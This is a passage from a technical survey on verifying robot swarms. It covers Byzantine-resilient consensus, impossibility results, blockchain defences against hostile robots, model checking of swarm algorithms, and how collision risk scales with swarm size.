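Robots often have to agree on a number, such as a speed or an estimate. In the simplest method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own value and its neighbours'. A single robot that never changes its value can pull all the others towards it. Suppose five robots are all in radio range of one another. Four are normal and start with preferred speeds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres per second, while the fifth is hostile and keeps broadcasting 100. After one round of averaging, the normal robots are all at 40. After two they are at 52, and they keep climbing towards 100.

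*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a rule that prevents this. Each robot discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It also discards the F smallest of the values below its own, with the same exception, then averages the rest with its own value. In the example F is 1, so the robot at 20 discards 100 and 10, and averages 20, 30 and 40 to get 30. The robot at 10 has no smaller value to discard, so it discards only 100 and averages 10, 20, 30 and 40 to get 25.

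| Round | Plain averaging | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 25, 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | 52, 52, 52, 52 | 28.75, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 61.6, 61.6, 61.6, 61.6 | 29.69, 30, 30, 30 |

LeBlanc and colleagues require agreement and safety from the normal robots. Agreement means that their values converge to a single number, and safety means that their values never leave the range in which they started, here 10 to 40.

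The safety proof only has to cover one round. Only hostile neighbours can send values above the highest normal value, and a robot has at most F hostile neighbours, so it receives at most F such values. These are the largest values it receives, so it discards them all. It discards values below the lowest normal value in the same way. The values it keeps all lie within the normal range, so their average does too. The range therefore never widens, which makes it an invariant of the kind Lamport used. The proof holds for any network, however sparse, even if the hostile robots collude and know everything about the swarm.

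### Agreement needs a well-connected network

Trimming can prevent agreement even when no robot is hostile. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot hears the other three in its own group and two in the other group, and F is 2. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every robot in the first group discards the two values above its own, and every robot in the second discards the two values below its own. No robot ever changes its value, although it would take the loss of five robots to disconnect the network.

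Agreement therefore depends on how many robots each robot can hear from outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that, if each hostile robot sends the same value to all its neighbours, trimming guarantees agreement against F hostile robots exactly when every two groups of robots with no member in common meet at least one of two conditions. Either every robot in one group hears at least F + 1 robots outside that group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups each hear that many outside their own.

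The proof tracks the gap between the highest and lowest normal values, much as a Lyapunov proof tracks *V*. The safety argument shows that the gap never grows. To show that it can't level off above zero, the proof puts robots near the top of the range in one group and those near the bottom in another. The condition ensures that some normal robot in one of these groups receives more values from outside its group than it can discard, so its value moves away from its group's. Repeating this step leaves one group with no normal robots, so the gap must shrink.

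Checking the condition means examining pairs of groups of robots, and the number of pairs rises from 90 for five robots to about 100 trillion for 30. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for arbitrary networks. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) turns the check into a standard type of optimisation problem. In a moving swarm, the links also keep changing. Agreement still follows if the network meets the condition repeatedly, with a bounded time between each occasion and the next, but no robot can confirm this from local information.

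Five robots that all hear one another can tolerate two hostile members if those members must broadcast the same message to everyone, but only one if hostile robots can send different messages to different neighbours. Suppose F is 2, three normal robots start at 10, 20 and 30, and two hostile robots send each normal robot that robot's own value. The robot at 10 discards 20 and 30, the robot at 20 discards 10 and 30, and the robot at 30 discards 10 and 20. All three never move, so they never agree. They satisfy the safety condition throughout, so a monitor that checked only the range would not detect the failure.

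### Agreement without time limits

The trimming rule works in rounds, so a robot always knows when to stop waiting for messages. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers computers without this advantage. Each computer must choose 0 or 1. Every message arrives, but it may take any length of time, and one computer may stop without warning. The others can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow.

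Fischer and colleagues call a protocol partially correct if no two computers can ever decide differently and both outcomes are possible. The first condition is a safety property, and a protocol can satisfy it. But they proved that every partially correct protocol in their setting has some run in which no computer ever decides.

They call a state bivalent if it can still lead to either outcome. Assuming that the protocol always reaches a decision, they show that at least one starting state is bivalent. They then show that from any bivalent state, the system can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and still end in a bivalent state. Repeating this for every message in turn produces an endless run without a decision, which contradicts the assumption.

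No computer fails in that run. Each one takes infinitely many steps and receives every message sent to it, so the usual fairness assumptions don't exclude the run. As with the two groups of four robots, the problem comes from having to tolerate a fault. A protocol that must survive the loss of any one computer has to be able to decide without it, and because of this, an unlucky order of messages can delay the decision forever.

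Fischer and colleagues stressed that their result doesn't make the problem unsolvable in practice. LeBlanc and colleagues, for example, avoid the result by assuming synchronous rounds. They also require only that the robots approach a common value, not that they commit to one. If a swarm must commit to one of two exits and its radio delays have no limit, a deterministic program that tolerates even one silent failure can guarantee that the robots never commit to different exits, but not that they ever commit to one.

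### Meeting at a point with one hostile robot

Robots that only look and move face a stricter limit. In *Fault-Tolerant Gathering Algorithms for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Agmon and Peleg (2006) studied memoryless robots that must meet at one point. They found that most existing algorithms failed if one robot stopped moving, because in some arrangements only that robot was supposed to move. Their own algorithm tolerates one stopped robot in semi-synchronous rounds.

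No algorithm can make three robots meet in semi-synchronous rounds, or even get arbitrarily close, if one of them is Byzantine. The proof assumes an adversary that controls the hostile robot, chooses which robots act in each round, and may stop a normal robot before it reaches its target.

First suppose that the algorithm keeps a robot in place for some arrangement in which the normal robots have not yet met. The adversary activates one normal robot when that robot sees such an arrangement, so it doesn't move. The hostile robot then moves so that the other normal robot sees an equivalent arrangement, and the adversary activates that robot, which also stays put. By switching between these two positions, the hostile robot keeps both normal robots still forever, even though each gets infinitely many turns.

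An algorithm that always tells every robot to move fails for a different reason. Agmon and Peleg show that if the three robots start in a line, the adversary can make two of them move further apart, sometimes by stopping one early, and make the third robot the hostile one. When the two normal robots later come closer, the adversary stops them at their original distance and returns the hostile robot to its original position relative to them. The robots have no memory, so they can't recognize the earlier arrangement, and the cycle repeats.

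If all the robots act in every round, gathering becomes possible again. Agmon and Peleg give an algorithm that tolerates *f* Byzantine robots among at least 3*f* + 1, so a group of five can tolerate one. The robots in their model are points that can't obstruct one another. A hostile robot can therefore prevent gathering but can't cause a collision, so the model has no safety property to violate.

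### Swarms with a shared ledger

Trimming never identifies which robots are lying, so some researchers instead try to exclude hostile robots with a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and no robot can rewrite alone. The record can hold programs, called smart contracts, whose results the robots accept as common decisions. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) presents a proof of concept for collective decision-making that clearly outperformed an existing method when the swarm contained Byzantine robots.

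Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested the idea on physical robots. Up to 24 small robots moved around a floor 1.9 metres square, covered in black and white tiles, and had to estimate the proportion of white tiles, which was 25 per cent. They could communicate only within 10 centimetres. Up to nine of them, or 37.5 per cent, were hostile and always reported that no tiles were white.

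A robot had to pay digital tokens to submit an estimate. The smart contract rewarded estimates close to the swarm's shared estimate and rejected outliers, which earned no reward. All robots received an allowance at longer and longer intervals, so hostile robots could submit a few estimates at first but soon ran out of tokens.

With nine hostile robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Nine reports of zero among 24 would pull a plain average down by about 9.4 points. The swarm took longer to reach a result as the number of hostile robots rose, because fewer of its estimates were valid. In simulations where a quarter of the robots were hostile, the median error stayed below 3 points for swarms of up to 120 robots. The system also occasionally penalised honest robots. In one simulated run, two of them sent poor estimates early and earned far fewer tokens than the others.

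This is good evidence that the contract protects against the attacks tested, which were constant or random false reports. But each setting had only five runs on real robots, and Strobel and colleagues warned that smarter robots could get round the contract.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, showed how hostile robots can manipulate the 2023 contract. The contract accepts estimates within 10 percentage points of the shared mean, and anyone can read that limit in its code. The hostile robots reported values 9 points below the mean, with a little noise so that the reports weren't identical. Each accepted report lowers the mean, and the next is 9 points below the new mean, so the estimate drifts towards zero. This works because the contract compares each report with a mean that the hostile robots have helped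 to set. The trimming rule resists this kind of drift because its range can't widen.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed test with a vote. A robot loses its membership if at least half of the submitted lists name it as a suspect. Each robot compiles its list by its own private method, so an attacker can't learn the threshold in advance. New robots must contribute a set number of valid estimates before they can vote. In simulation, requiring ten estimates instead of one reduced wrongful removals, and the swarm caught about as many hostile robots or more. The subtle attackers remained harder to find. When some of them were members from the start, they still made up around a third of the swarm, and the votes removed honest robots too.

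### Harm within the rules

LeBlanc and colleagues' safety condition protects people only if every value in the starting range is safe. Suppose half the robots want to pass a pillar 1 metre to its left and the other half want to pass 1 metre to its right. Both choices are safe, but their average leads into the pillar. A hostile robot can also influence the result without leaving the range. In the five-robot example, the others settle at about 31 centimetres per second if it always copies the fastest normal robot, and at about 19 if it always copies the slowest. If people are nearby, the higher speed may be harmful even though the proof of safety still holds.

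A Sybil attack, in which one robot pretends to be several, can break the assumption behind that proof. If the hostile robot at 100 invents a second identity that also reports 100, each normal robot receives the value twice and discards it only once. After one round, three of the four normal robots are at 47.5, outside the starting range.

Setting F higher to allow for this would sacrifice liveness. With F at 3 and only the original hostile robot present, the slowest normal robot would rise gradually from 10 to 20, and the others would stay at 20, 30 and 40 forever. Zakir and colleagues limit the attack by admitting a new robot only when the swarm removes one. Strobel and colleagues avoid it by fixing the membership in advance, which is practical for one owner's robots but not for a swarm that strangers can join.

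The containment swarm from Bristol would be vulnerable too, because its robots rely on their neighbours' reports to decide when to turn back. With beta at 2, a single hostile robot could broadcast under three invented identities and claim that each one hears every other robot. Robots that should turn back would then keep going, and the swarm could split.

A hostile robot can also do harm without sending any messages, by parking in a doorway or driving into someone. Agreement rules control only the values that normal robots adopt, and a robot that has been voted out of the swarm can keep moving. Barrier functions don't solve this, because a hostile robot will ignore its half of the inequality. A normal robot could try to satisfy the whole inequality alone, but it might be too slow to escape or have no room. Limits built into the hardware, such as motors too weak to reach a dangerous speed,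 would protect people better because they don't depend on what program the robot runs.

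## Model checking of robot swarms

The proofs described so far required someone to find an invariant, a barrier or a quantity that keeps decreasing. Model checking uses brute-force search instead. Engineers describe the swarm as a finite set of states, and a program searches all of them for a way the swarm could violate a stated property. This works for both safety and liveness, but only for a handful of robots unless engineers simplify the model drastically.

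### From a controller to a set of states

The alpha algorithm is simpler than the related rule that keeps the Bristol containment swarm together. Each robot counts the neighbours within radio range, rather than comparing neighbour lists, and turns round if the number falls below a threshold called alpha. It still turns at random once it regains contact, which keeps the swarm from clumping together. The robot has two modes, forward and coherence, and its next action depends on its mode and on whether it is connected.

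| Mode | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | keep going | turn round and switch to coherence |
| Coherence | turn left or right at random and switch to forward | keep going |

Real robots can be anywhere and face any direction, which gives infinitely many states. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) makes the number finite by putting the robots on a small square grid. A robot faces north, south, east or west and moves one square at a time. If it drives off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. Its radio reaches the eight squares around it.

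One robot's state consists of its square, its direction and its mode. On a 5 × 5 grid, this gives 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. The state of the swarm combines the states of all its robots, so a swarm of *r* robots on an *n* × *n* grid has (8*n*²)^*r* states.

| Grid | One robot | Two robots | Three robots | Ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 200 | 40,000 | 8 million | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 8 × 8 | 512 | 262,144 | 134 million | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

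These totals include some arrangements that the model forbids, such as two robots on one square, but they still show how quickly the number of states grows. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about three million years for ten robots on the smaller grid.

### Always, eventually and infinitely often

Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. The main ones are G, for "always", and F, for "eventually":

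- G *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later moment.
- F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later moment.
- G F *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often, because at every moment there is still another occurrence to come.
- F G *p* means that *p* holds permanently from some moment on.

"No two robots ever share a square" has the form G *p* and is a safety property. The other three forms normally express liveness and correspond to the three versions of the object-clustering task.

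If the property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample. For a safety property, this is a finite list of states that ends with the bad event. No such list can refute a liveness property. But because the model is finite, if a robot stays disconnected for long enough, the swarm must return to an earlier state, and it can then repeat the same moves forever. The counterexample to a liveness property is therefore a path that leads into a loop. This lets model checking refute liveness conclusively for a finite model, which no trial of a real swarm can do.

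### The connected swarm

*On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) specifies a simplified alpha algorithm in temporal logic, with alpha set to 1. It also states two emergent properties of the swarm, both of which are liveness properties. The first is that, infinitely often, all robots have a neighbour at the same moment. The second is that, from some moment on, every robot always has at least *k* neighbours.

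Neither property ensures that the swarm stays connected. With *k* = 2, six robots could separate into two groups of three and satisfy both properties forever. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the alpha algorithm can produce such splits, and say that they wanted to demonstrate the approach, not derive a full specification.

They also divided each robot's program into a safety part, which lists the legal moves, and a liveness part, which states what the robot does in each of the four cases in the first table. Both parts are safety properties by Alpern and Schneider's definition, since a robot that makes the wrong move violates them at that step. The formula for the swarm lets one robot act at a time but doesn't require every robot to get a turn. A robot could therefore lose its only neighbour and never get a turn to follow it, so a proof of either emergent property would need a fairness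 assumption.

*Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, a conference version of this work, reported from early experiments that an automatic theorem prover could carry out proofs of this kind, although slowly. The 2012 study instead used the model checker NuSMV to check that each robot, taken separately, is connected infinitely often. This is a liveness property of the individual robot, and it is slightly weaker than the 2005 version because the robots needn't all be connected at the same moment.

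Dixon and colleagues tested two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, and three robots on some of the same grids. When the robots could act in any order, provided each kept getting chances to act, the property failed even for two robots. In one counterexample, one robot drives west forever and the other south, each looking for the other. The property also failed when the robots took turns. It held only when both robots moved simultaneously, and then it held on every grid tested.

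They had expected the first kind of timing to be the most realistic, since no two robots run at exactly the same speed. They rejected it because it lets one robot take hundreds of steps while the other waits. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so two that lose contact react at almost the same time. The argument is reasonable, but the only favourable result still depends on a timing assumption they adopted after the alternatives had failed.

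With three robots, the property failed even under simultaneous movement. In the simplest counterexample, two robots drive north in contact, while a third beside them starts facing south. After one step the third robot has lost contact, so it turns north too, but it is now two squares behind the nearer of the others. All three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two don't turn back, because each still has a neighbour. On the 5 × 5 grid, the arrangement recurs every five steps, so the run can repeat forever.

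A longer radio range didn't help, and neither did setting alpha to 2. With alpha at 2, all three robots could end up driving in the same direction in coherence mode, each too far from one of the others to count as connected.

Nembrini had already described in 2005 how a swarm can split where a single link joins two parts of it, and the improved beta algorithm addressed this flaw. The model checker found it automatically, though, and Dixon and colleagues reproduced runs of the same form in a separate simulation. They also proved that if robots that move simultaneously fail on one grid, and the failure doesn't depend on the grid wrapping around at its edges, they can fail on every larger grid. They had no such result for successes, so passing on an 8 × 8 grid doesn't show that the robots will pass on a 9 × 9 grid.

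The property can also hold when the swarm splits. With four robots and alpha at 1, two pairs could drive apart forever while each robot stayed connected to its partner. Dixon and colleagues noted this, but their swarms were too small for it to happen. A deadline for regaining contact wouldn't help, because no robot in either pair ever loses contact. It would also enlarge the model, because checking that a given robot is never out of contact for more than ten steps requires counting those steps, which multiplies the number of states by about 11.

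### Counting robots instead of following them

Exploiting symmetry partly reduces state explosion. A model checker can treat two arrangements as one if they differ only by a swap of identical robots. This divides the number of states by up to 6 for three robots and by up to 3.6 million for ten. Even after this reduction, ten robots on a 5 × 5 grid would still have about 3 × 10¹⁶ states.

Engineers can shrink the model far more by leaving out the robots' positions and recording only how many robots are in each mode. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) did this for robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. Each robot is searching, grabbing, depositing, heading home or resting. Tracking 100 robots individually would give 5¹⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, but counting the robots in each mode gives only about 4.6 million.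 Timers and energy levels increase both totals.

One study used PRISM, a model checker that also calculates probabilities, to check properties of a whole swarm of foraging robots. The swarm starts with 2 million units of energy, spends energy on searching and gains it from food. With 100 to 500 robots, its energy never fell below 1.9 million during the modelled period, even as food became scarcer. In a second version of the model, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.99 that at least ten robots are searching at every moment after 2,000 seconds. Both are formally safety properties, because a single moment below the limit violates them, but an engineer would treat the results as evidence that the swarm does its job.

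The probabilities are hard to interpret. At each step, the model moves the expected share of robots from one mode to another, rounded to whole robots, so chance plays little part in a run. For example, PRISM returned 0.59 for the property that energy stays at or above its starting level after 2,000 seconds, but that query covered every swarm size from 100 to 500 and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1. The figure therefore seems to be the share of settings in which the swarm succeeds, so the owner of a particular swarm couldn't use it to judge how likely that swarm is to lose energy.

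Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012), in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, used the same kind of model to design a swarm. They stated the properties first, improved a model until it satisfied them reasonably well, and only then programmed the robots. The main property was that all the robots are in the same one of two black areas within 1,000 seconds. The deadline makes this formally a safety property. A second property required a complete group to stay together for at least 10 seconds with a probability of at least 0.67. Staying together for that long is also formally a safety property, and both properties concern the swarm as a whole.

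In the first model, a robot left a black area with a fixed probability. In the second, it was less likely to leave if it had more neighbours. The table gives the probability of meeting the 1,000-second deadline in the models, and the number of successful runs in simulation and on e-pucks.

| Robots | First model | Second model | Simulation | E-pucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
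| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 | not tried |
| 50 | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

The model helped the designers find a much better rule, but it overestimated how well larger swarms would perform. It left out the time robots spend avoiding one another and the way parked robots block others from entering. Brambilla and colleagues then lowered the modelled probability that a robot enters an area until the predictions matched the simulation. The hardware trials used ten robots, the swarm size for which the original model had worked best.

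Counting also hides what happens to individual robots. "At least ten robots are searching" can be true at every moment while one robot searches forever without success. The reconnection property that Dixon and colleagues checked can't be stated using counts alone. Because the robots are identical, an engineer can follow one and count the rest, but checking for collisions also requires the robots' positions, and including those brings back most of the states. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) add in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that symmetry reduction and counting, as researchers had applied them to swarms, cover only robots that all behave alike. A swarm with one faulty robot has two kinds of robot, which the model has to represent separately.

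### One check for every swarm size

A standard model check covers one swarm size. In parameterised model checking, engineers write a template for a single robot and try to show that a property holds for any number of copies. *Towards the formal verification of correctness and robustness of robot swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) summarises several procedures for this, some based on cutoffs.

A cutoff for a property is a swarm size, such as five, with a proof that if the property holds in every swarm up to that size, it holds in every larger one. An ordinary model checker can then examine the small swarms, and the result covers a swarm of thousands. Cutoffs can work for liveness as well as safety.

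A cutoff has to be proved, because results for small swarms may not hold for larger ones. With simultaneous movement, the alpha algorithm worked for two robots and failed for three. The proof usually has to show that anything that can happen to a few robots in a huge swarm can also happen to them in a small one, where fewer robots produce the same effects as all the others. This generally requires robots built from a fixed set of templates, interactions that don't depend on the exact size of the swarm, and a property that concerns a fixed number of robots. For example, "all robots eventually dock" has no cutoff if robots can dock only in pairs, because it fails for every odd number of robots.

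Some emergent behaviours, such as the e-pucks' movement towards the beacon, also need a minimum number of robots, so an engineer wants to know whether there is a swarm size above which the behaviour always appears. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that parameterised methods can verify emergence, but someone still has to state the emergent property before the search begins.

Parameterised model checking can also deal with faults. The aim is to show that a property holds in every swarm where the share of faulty robots stays below a limit. Software inserts faults into a correct template, and the model checker examines the altered design. This could test an assumption such as Bjerknes and Winfield's 10 per cent limit on failed robots for swarms of all sizes, at least in the model and for the kinds of fault that someone has described.

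### Continuous time

Grids and counts leave out quantities that change smoothly. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) includes them by using hybrid automata, which combine separate modes with continuous variables. In the paper's example, each robot has a clock that rises steadily, and the robot flashes a light when its clock reaches a threshold. The other robots respond by moving their own clocks forward until all the robots flash together, and this synchronisation is a liveness property of the swarm.

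They verified it for up to 280 robots, and the largest case took under four minutes, but only with exact starting values for the clocks. When each clock could start anywhere in an interval a hundredth of the threshold wide, the analysis succeeded for two robots and didn't finish within a minute for three. With exact starting values, the swarm has essentially one possible run, so the result for 280 robots is closer to one careful simulation than to a guarantee for the swarm. The model also leaves out the robots' positions.

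### The cloakroom study

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, checked for harm as well as success. Their swarm works in the public cloakroom for which the AERoS process had already produced safety requirements. Five robots, each 25 centimetres across, search an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers and take them to a strip along one wall. A fire exit is on the far side of the arena.

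They focused on three requirements:

- No robot may enter a red zone in front of the exit, 85 centimetres by 185.
- No more than one robot at a time may enter an amber zone, a 50-centimetre margin around the red one.
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still for over 10 seconds outside the deposit strip. With five robots, this means none.

All three are safety properties in both senses. A single robot can violate the first, while the other two set limits for the swarm as a whole.

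The model has six modes: searching, picking up, dropping off, and a separate avoidance mode for each. Abeywickrama and colleagues filled it with data from two simulators. The simpler one treats carriers as circles and assumes perfect object detection. The other includes friction, collisions and realistic noise, and uses the same control code as the real robots. They ran the simpler one 1,000 times and the other ten times, for 200 seconds per run.

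The researchers averaged the runs and calculated the share of robots in each mode at successive moments. They sorted these shares into five levels, from low to high, and used them as the model's probabilities. The model also included whether robots had entered the red or amber zone at each moment. The researchers then checked about 55 properties in PRISM.

The red-zone requirement failed. A robot was in the red zone in 14 states of the model built from the simpler simulator and in 46 states of the model built from the detailed one. In the simpler simulator's model, the counterexample reached the red zone at the 11th time step. The averages reported with these counts, 0.07 and 0.23, imply that each model has 200 states, which is also the number of moments sampled. The models therefore seem to replay the averaged simulations second by second instead of branching into everything the controller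 could do. If so, an exhaustive search can't find a violation that didn't occur in the simulations.

The properties also revealed a possible liveness problem. In the simpler simulation, robots were in avoidance modes more often than in working ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress. They plan to add random time limits to the avoidance modes.

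They then ran five trials with real robots, tracked by overhead cameras, to test the fire-exit requirement. The table compares the average times per trial with those from the detailed simulator.

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

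The swarm violated the fire-exit requirement in both simulations and in the robot trials, but the amber zone stayed crowded four times as long with real robots as in the detailed simulation. The cameras sometimes lost sight of robots, for example under carriers, and recorded positions only 79 to 90 per cent of the time. The swarm exceeded the limit on stationary robots in the simpler simulation, but the robot trials didn't test this limit.

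This agreement is convincing because one clear violation is enough to refute a safety property, even if the averages are rough. It is also unsurprising, since the robots wandered at random and the tape marking the zones had no effect on them. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit so that robots can avoid it, then repeating the checks. If the improved swarm passed, five trials and a model that replays simulations would be much weaker evidence, because they could easily miss a rare blockage.

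### Whether safety has received less work

The table counts the main properties in only the studies discussed here. Where a study calculates the probability of an event, the table classifies the event. The table omits Kouvaros and Lomuscio because they describe methods rather than one particular property.

| Study | Property | Formal sense | Engineering sense | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected swarm, 2005 | All robots have a neighbour at once, infinitely often | liveness | liveness | swarm |
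| Connected swarm, 2005 | Eventually every robot always has *k* neighbours | liveness | liveness | swarm |
| Connected swarm, 2012 | Each robot is connected infinitely often | liveness | liveness | one robot |
| Foraging | Energy never falls below 1.9 million | safety | liveness | swarm |
| Foraging | Energy stays at its starting level or above after 2,000 s | safety | liveness | swarm |
| Foraging | At least ten robots search after 2,000 s | safety | liveness | swarm |
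| Gathering | All robots are in one area within 1,000 s | safety | liveness | swarm |
| Gathering | A complete group lasts at least 10 s | safety | liveness | swarm |
| Flashing robots | All clocks synchronise | liveness | liveness | swarm |
| Cloakroom | No robot enters the red zone | safety | safety | one robot |
| Cloakroom | No more than one robot enters the amber zone | safety | safety | swarm |
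| Cloakroom | Fewer than 10 per cent stand still outside the deposit strip | safety | safety | swarm |

Of the twelve properties, eight are safety properties in the formal sense and four are liveness properties. In the engineering sense only three concern safety, and all three come from the cloakroom study, which started from a list of hazards. The count therefore supports the view that safety has received less work only if the terms are used in the engineering sense. Twelve properties are also a small sample, and the proofs discussed earlier covered collisions far more.

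This gap probably comes from the models rather than the model checkers, which are well suited to finding bad events. The models left out much of what could cause harm. Konur and colleagues omitted collision avoidance, Brambilla and colleagues ignored interference between robots, and Schupp and colleagues modelled only clocks. The sample NuSMV file from the 2012 study has a line forbidding two robots from occupying the same square, so checking that model could never have found a collision.

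*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell et al., 2019) surveys a much wider range of robots. Its table of studies lists formalisms, tools and case studies, so it doesn't directly show how often researchers checked safety or liveness. Several of its entries on road vehicles deal with avoiding collisions, while its swarm entries include two on foraging and one on navigation with the alpha algorithm. This is only a hint, but it fits the tally and suggests that researchers more often started with a task when they verified swarms than when they verified vehicles, where they often started with a crash they wanted to prevent.

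## Models of the average robot and the risk to a single pair

Some models used in model checking count the robots in each mode, while rate equations track only the average counts. In 2005, Winfield and colleagues reported that equations of this kind, and a related probabilistic model by Martinoli, were promising for liveness. Averages suit liveness because a swarm can usually do its job if most of its robots do theirs. But averages can hide a harmful collision, because it needs only two robots, too few to change an average much.

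### From one robot's program to an equation for the swarm

*A probabilistic model for understanding and comparing collective aggregation mechanisms* (Martinoli, Ijspeert and colleagues, 1999) applied the probabilistic approach to aggregation. *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems* (Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan) explains how such models work. The models treat each encounter with an object or another robot as a random event instead of calculating the robots' paths. The probability of each event comes from simple geometry and from experiments with one or two real robots. A computer then runs one series of random events for each robot.

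Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how to derive an equation for the average behavior of a swarm from a robot's program. Suppose *N* robots search for jobs, and each robot that finds one works on it and then searches again. On average, *S* robots are searching and *W* are working. A searching robot finds a job at rate *a*, and a job takes time *τ* on average.

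In a short time Δ*t*, each searching robot has a probability *a*Δ*t* of starting work, and each working robot has a probability Δ*t*/*τ* of finishing. The average number of searching robots therefore falls by *aS*Δ*t* and rises by *W*Δ*t*/*τ*. Dividing by Δ*t* gives the rate equation:

d*S*/d*t* = −*aS* + *W*/*τ*

Since *W* = *N* − *S*, the two terms balance when *S* = *N*/(1 + *aτ*). For example, if there are 100 robots, each searching robot finds a job at a rate of 0.2 per second, and a job takes 20 seconds, the terms balance with 20 robots searching and 80 working. The gap between *S* and its balance value shrinks by a fixed proportion each second. If all 100 robots start out searching, the gap falls from 80 to about 6.6 after ten seconds. The square of the gap is a Lyapunov function, which proves that the average swarm converges to the balance.

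The equation is as easy to solve for a thousand robots as for ten, an advantage that Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues (2001) noted in *A macroscopic analytical model of collaboration in distributed robotic systems*. But it predicts the average of many runs, and a single run may differ.

A model of the average robot also becomes an approximation when robots affect one another. Suppose 20 robots crowd round the nest in half of all runs and none do in the other half. The average is 10 robots, which form 45 pairs. But 20 robots form 190 pairs, so the true average is 95 pairs. An equation that uses only the average number of robots would miss more than half of the possible encounters, where collisions could happen.

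Lerman and colleagues applied the method to robots that collect pucks and carry them home. Robots that come close to each other spend about three seconds avoiding a collision. The model predicts a best swarm size, beyond which extra robots slow the work down, and this size is smaller if avoidance takes longer. These predictions agreed well with simulations of one to 20 robots. In another task, where two robots have to cooperate to pull a stick out of a hole, a more detailed model matched simulations of as few as eight robots.

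This is good evidence about how fast a swarm works. But in the puck model, robots always avoid collisions. A robot that meets another loses some time and then resumes its task, and the model has no state for a crashed robot. An engineer could add one, but would then need to know how often robots crash in a crowd, which experiments with one or two robots can't show.

### Why the containment swarm did not fit

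Winfield and colleagues could not apply either model directly to the containment swarm. In these models, a robot's chance of meeting something depends roughly on the share of the arena it sweeps, which assumes that the arena has edges and that robots and objects are spread evenly over it. The containment swarm moves in unbounded space, and its program keeps the robots together. Whether a robot turns back also depends on which of its neighbours can receive one another's signals, which a count of robots in each state doesn't include.

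Winfield, Liu and colleagues (2008) later adapted the probabilistic approach to swarms of this type in *Modelling a wireless connected swarm of mobile robots*. They had to develop a new way to estimate the probabilities from a single robot's viewpoint, and they checked the model step by step against simulations. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* describes the plain rate equation as too coarse when robots' interactions are correlated in space, and adds each robot's position to the model. The optimism in 2005 about liveness was therefore reasonable, at least for a swarm's average behaviour.

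### What happens as the swarm grows

Suppose each of *N* robots reaches its destination with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The share that arrives then has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/*N*), which shrinks as the swarm grows. Now suppose each robot also has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful collision. The chance of at least one harmful collision is 1 − 0.9999^*N*, which rises with the size of the swarm.

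| Robots | Standard deviation of the share arriving | Chance that at least 80% arrive | Chance of at least one harmful collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 93% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | almost 100% | 63% |

The result depends on how strict each requirement is. If every robot had to arrive, the chance of success would be 35 per cent for ten robots and about 0.003 per cent for a hundred. A safety requirement that allowed 1 per cent of the robots to collide would become easier to meet as the swarm grew. But safety requirements are normally strict and liveness requirements rarely are, because customers can usually accept a few missing robots but not a few injured people.

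Both calculations assume that robots succeed or fail independently. If the correlation between any two robots' arrivals is *ρ*, the standard deviation levels off at √(0.9 × 0.1 × *ρ*) instead of shrinking to zero. With a correlation of 0.1, this limit is 0.095, so even a swarm of a million robots is no more predictable than ten independent ones.

If collisions are perfectly correlated, either all the robots collide or none do. The chance of any collision is then only 0.01 per cent at any swarm size, but the average number of robots that collide is the same as it would be without correlation.

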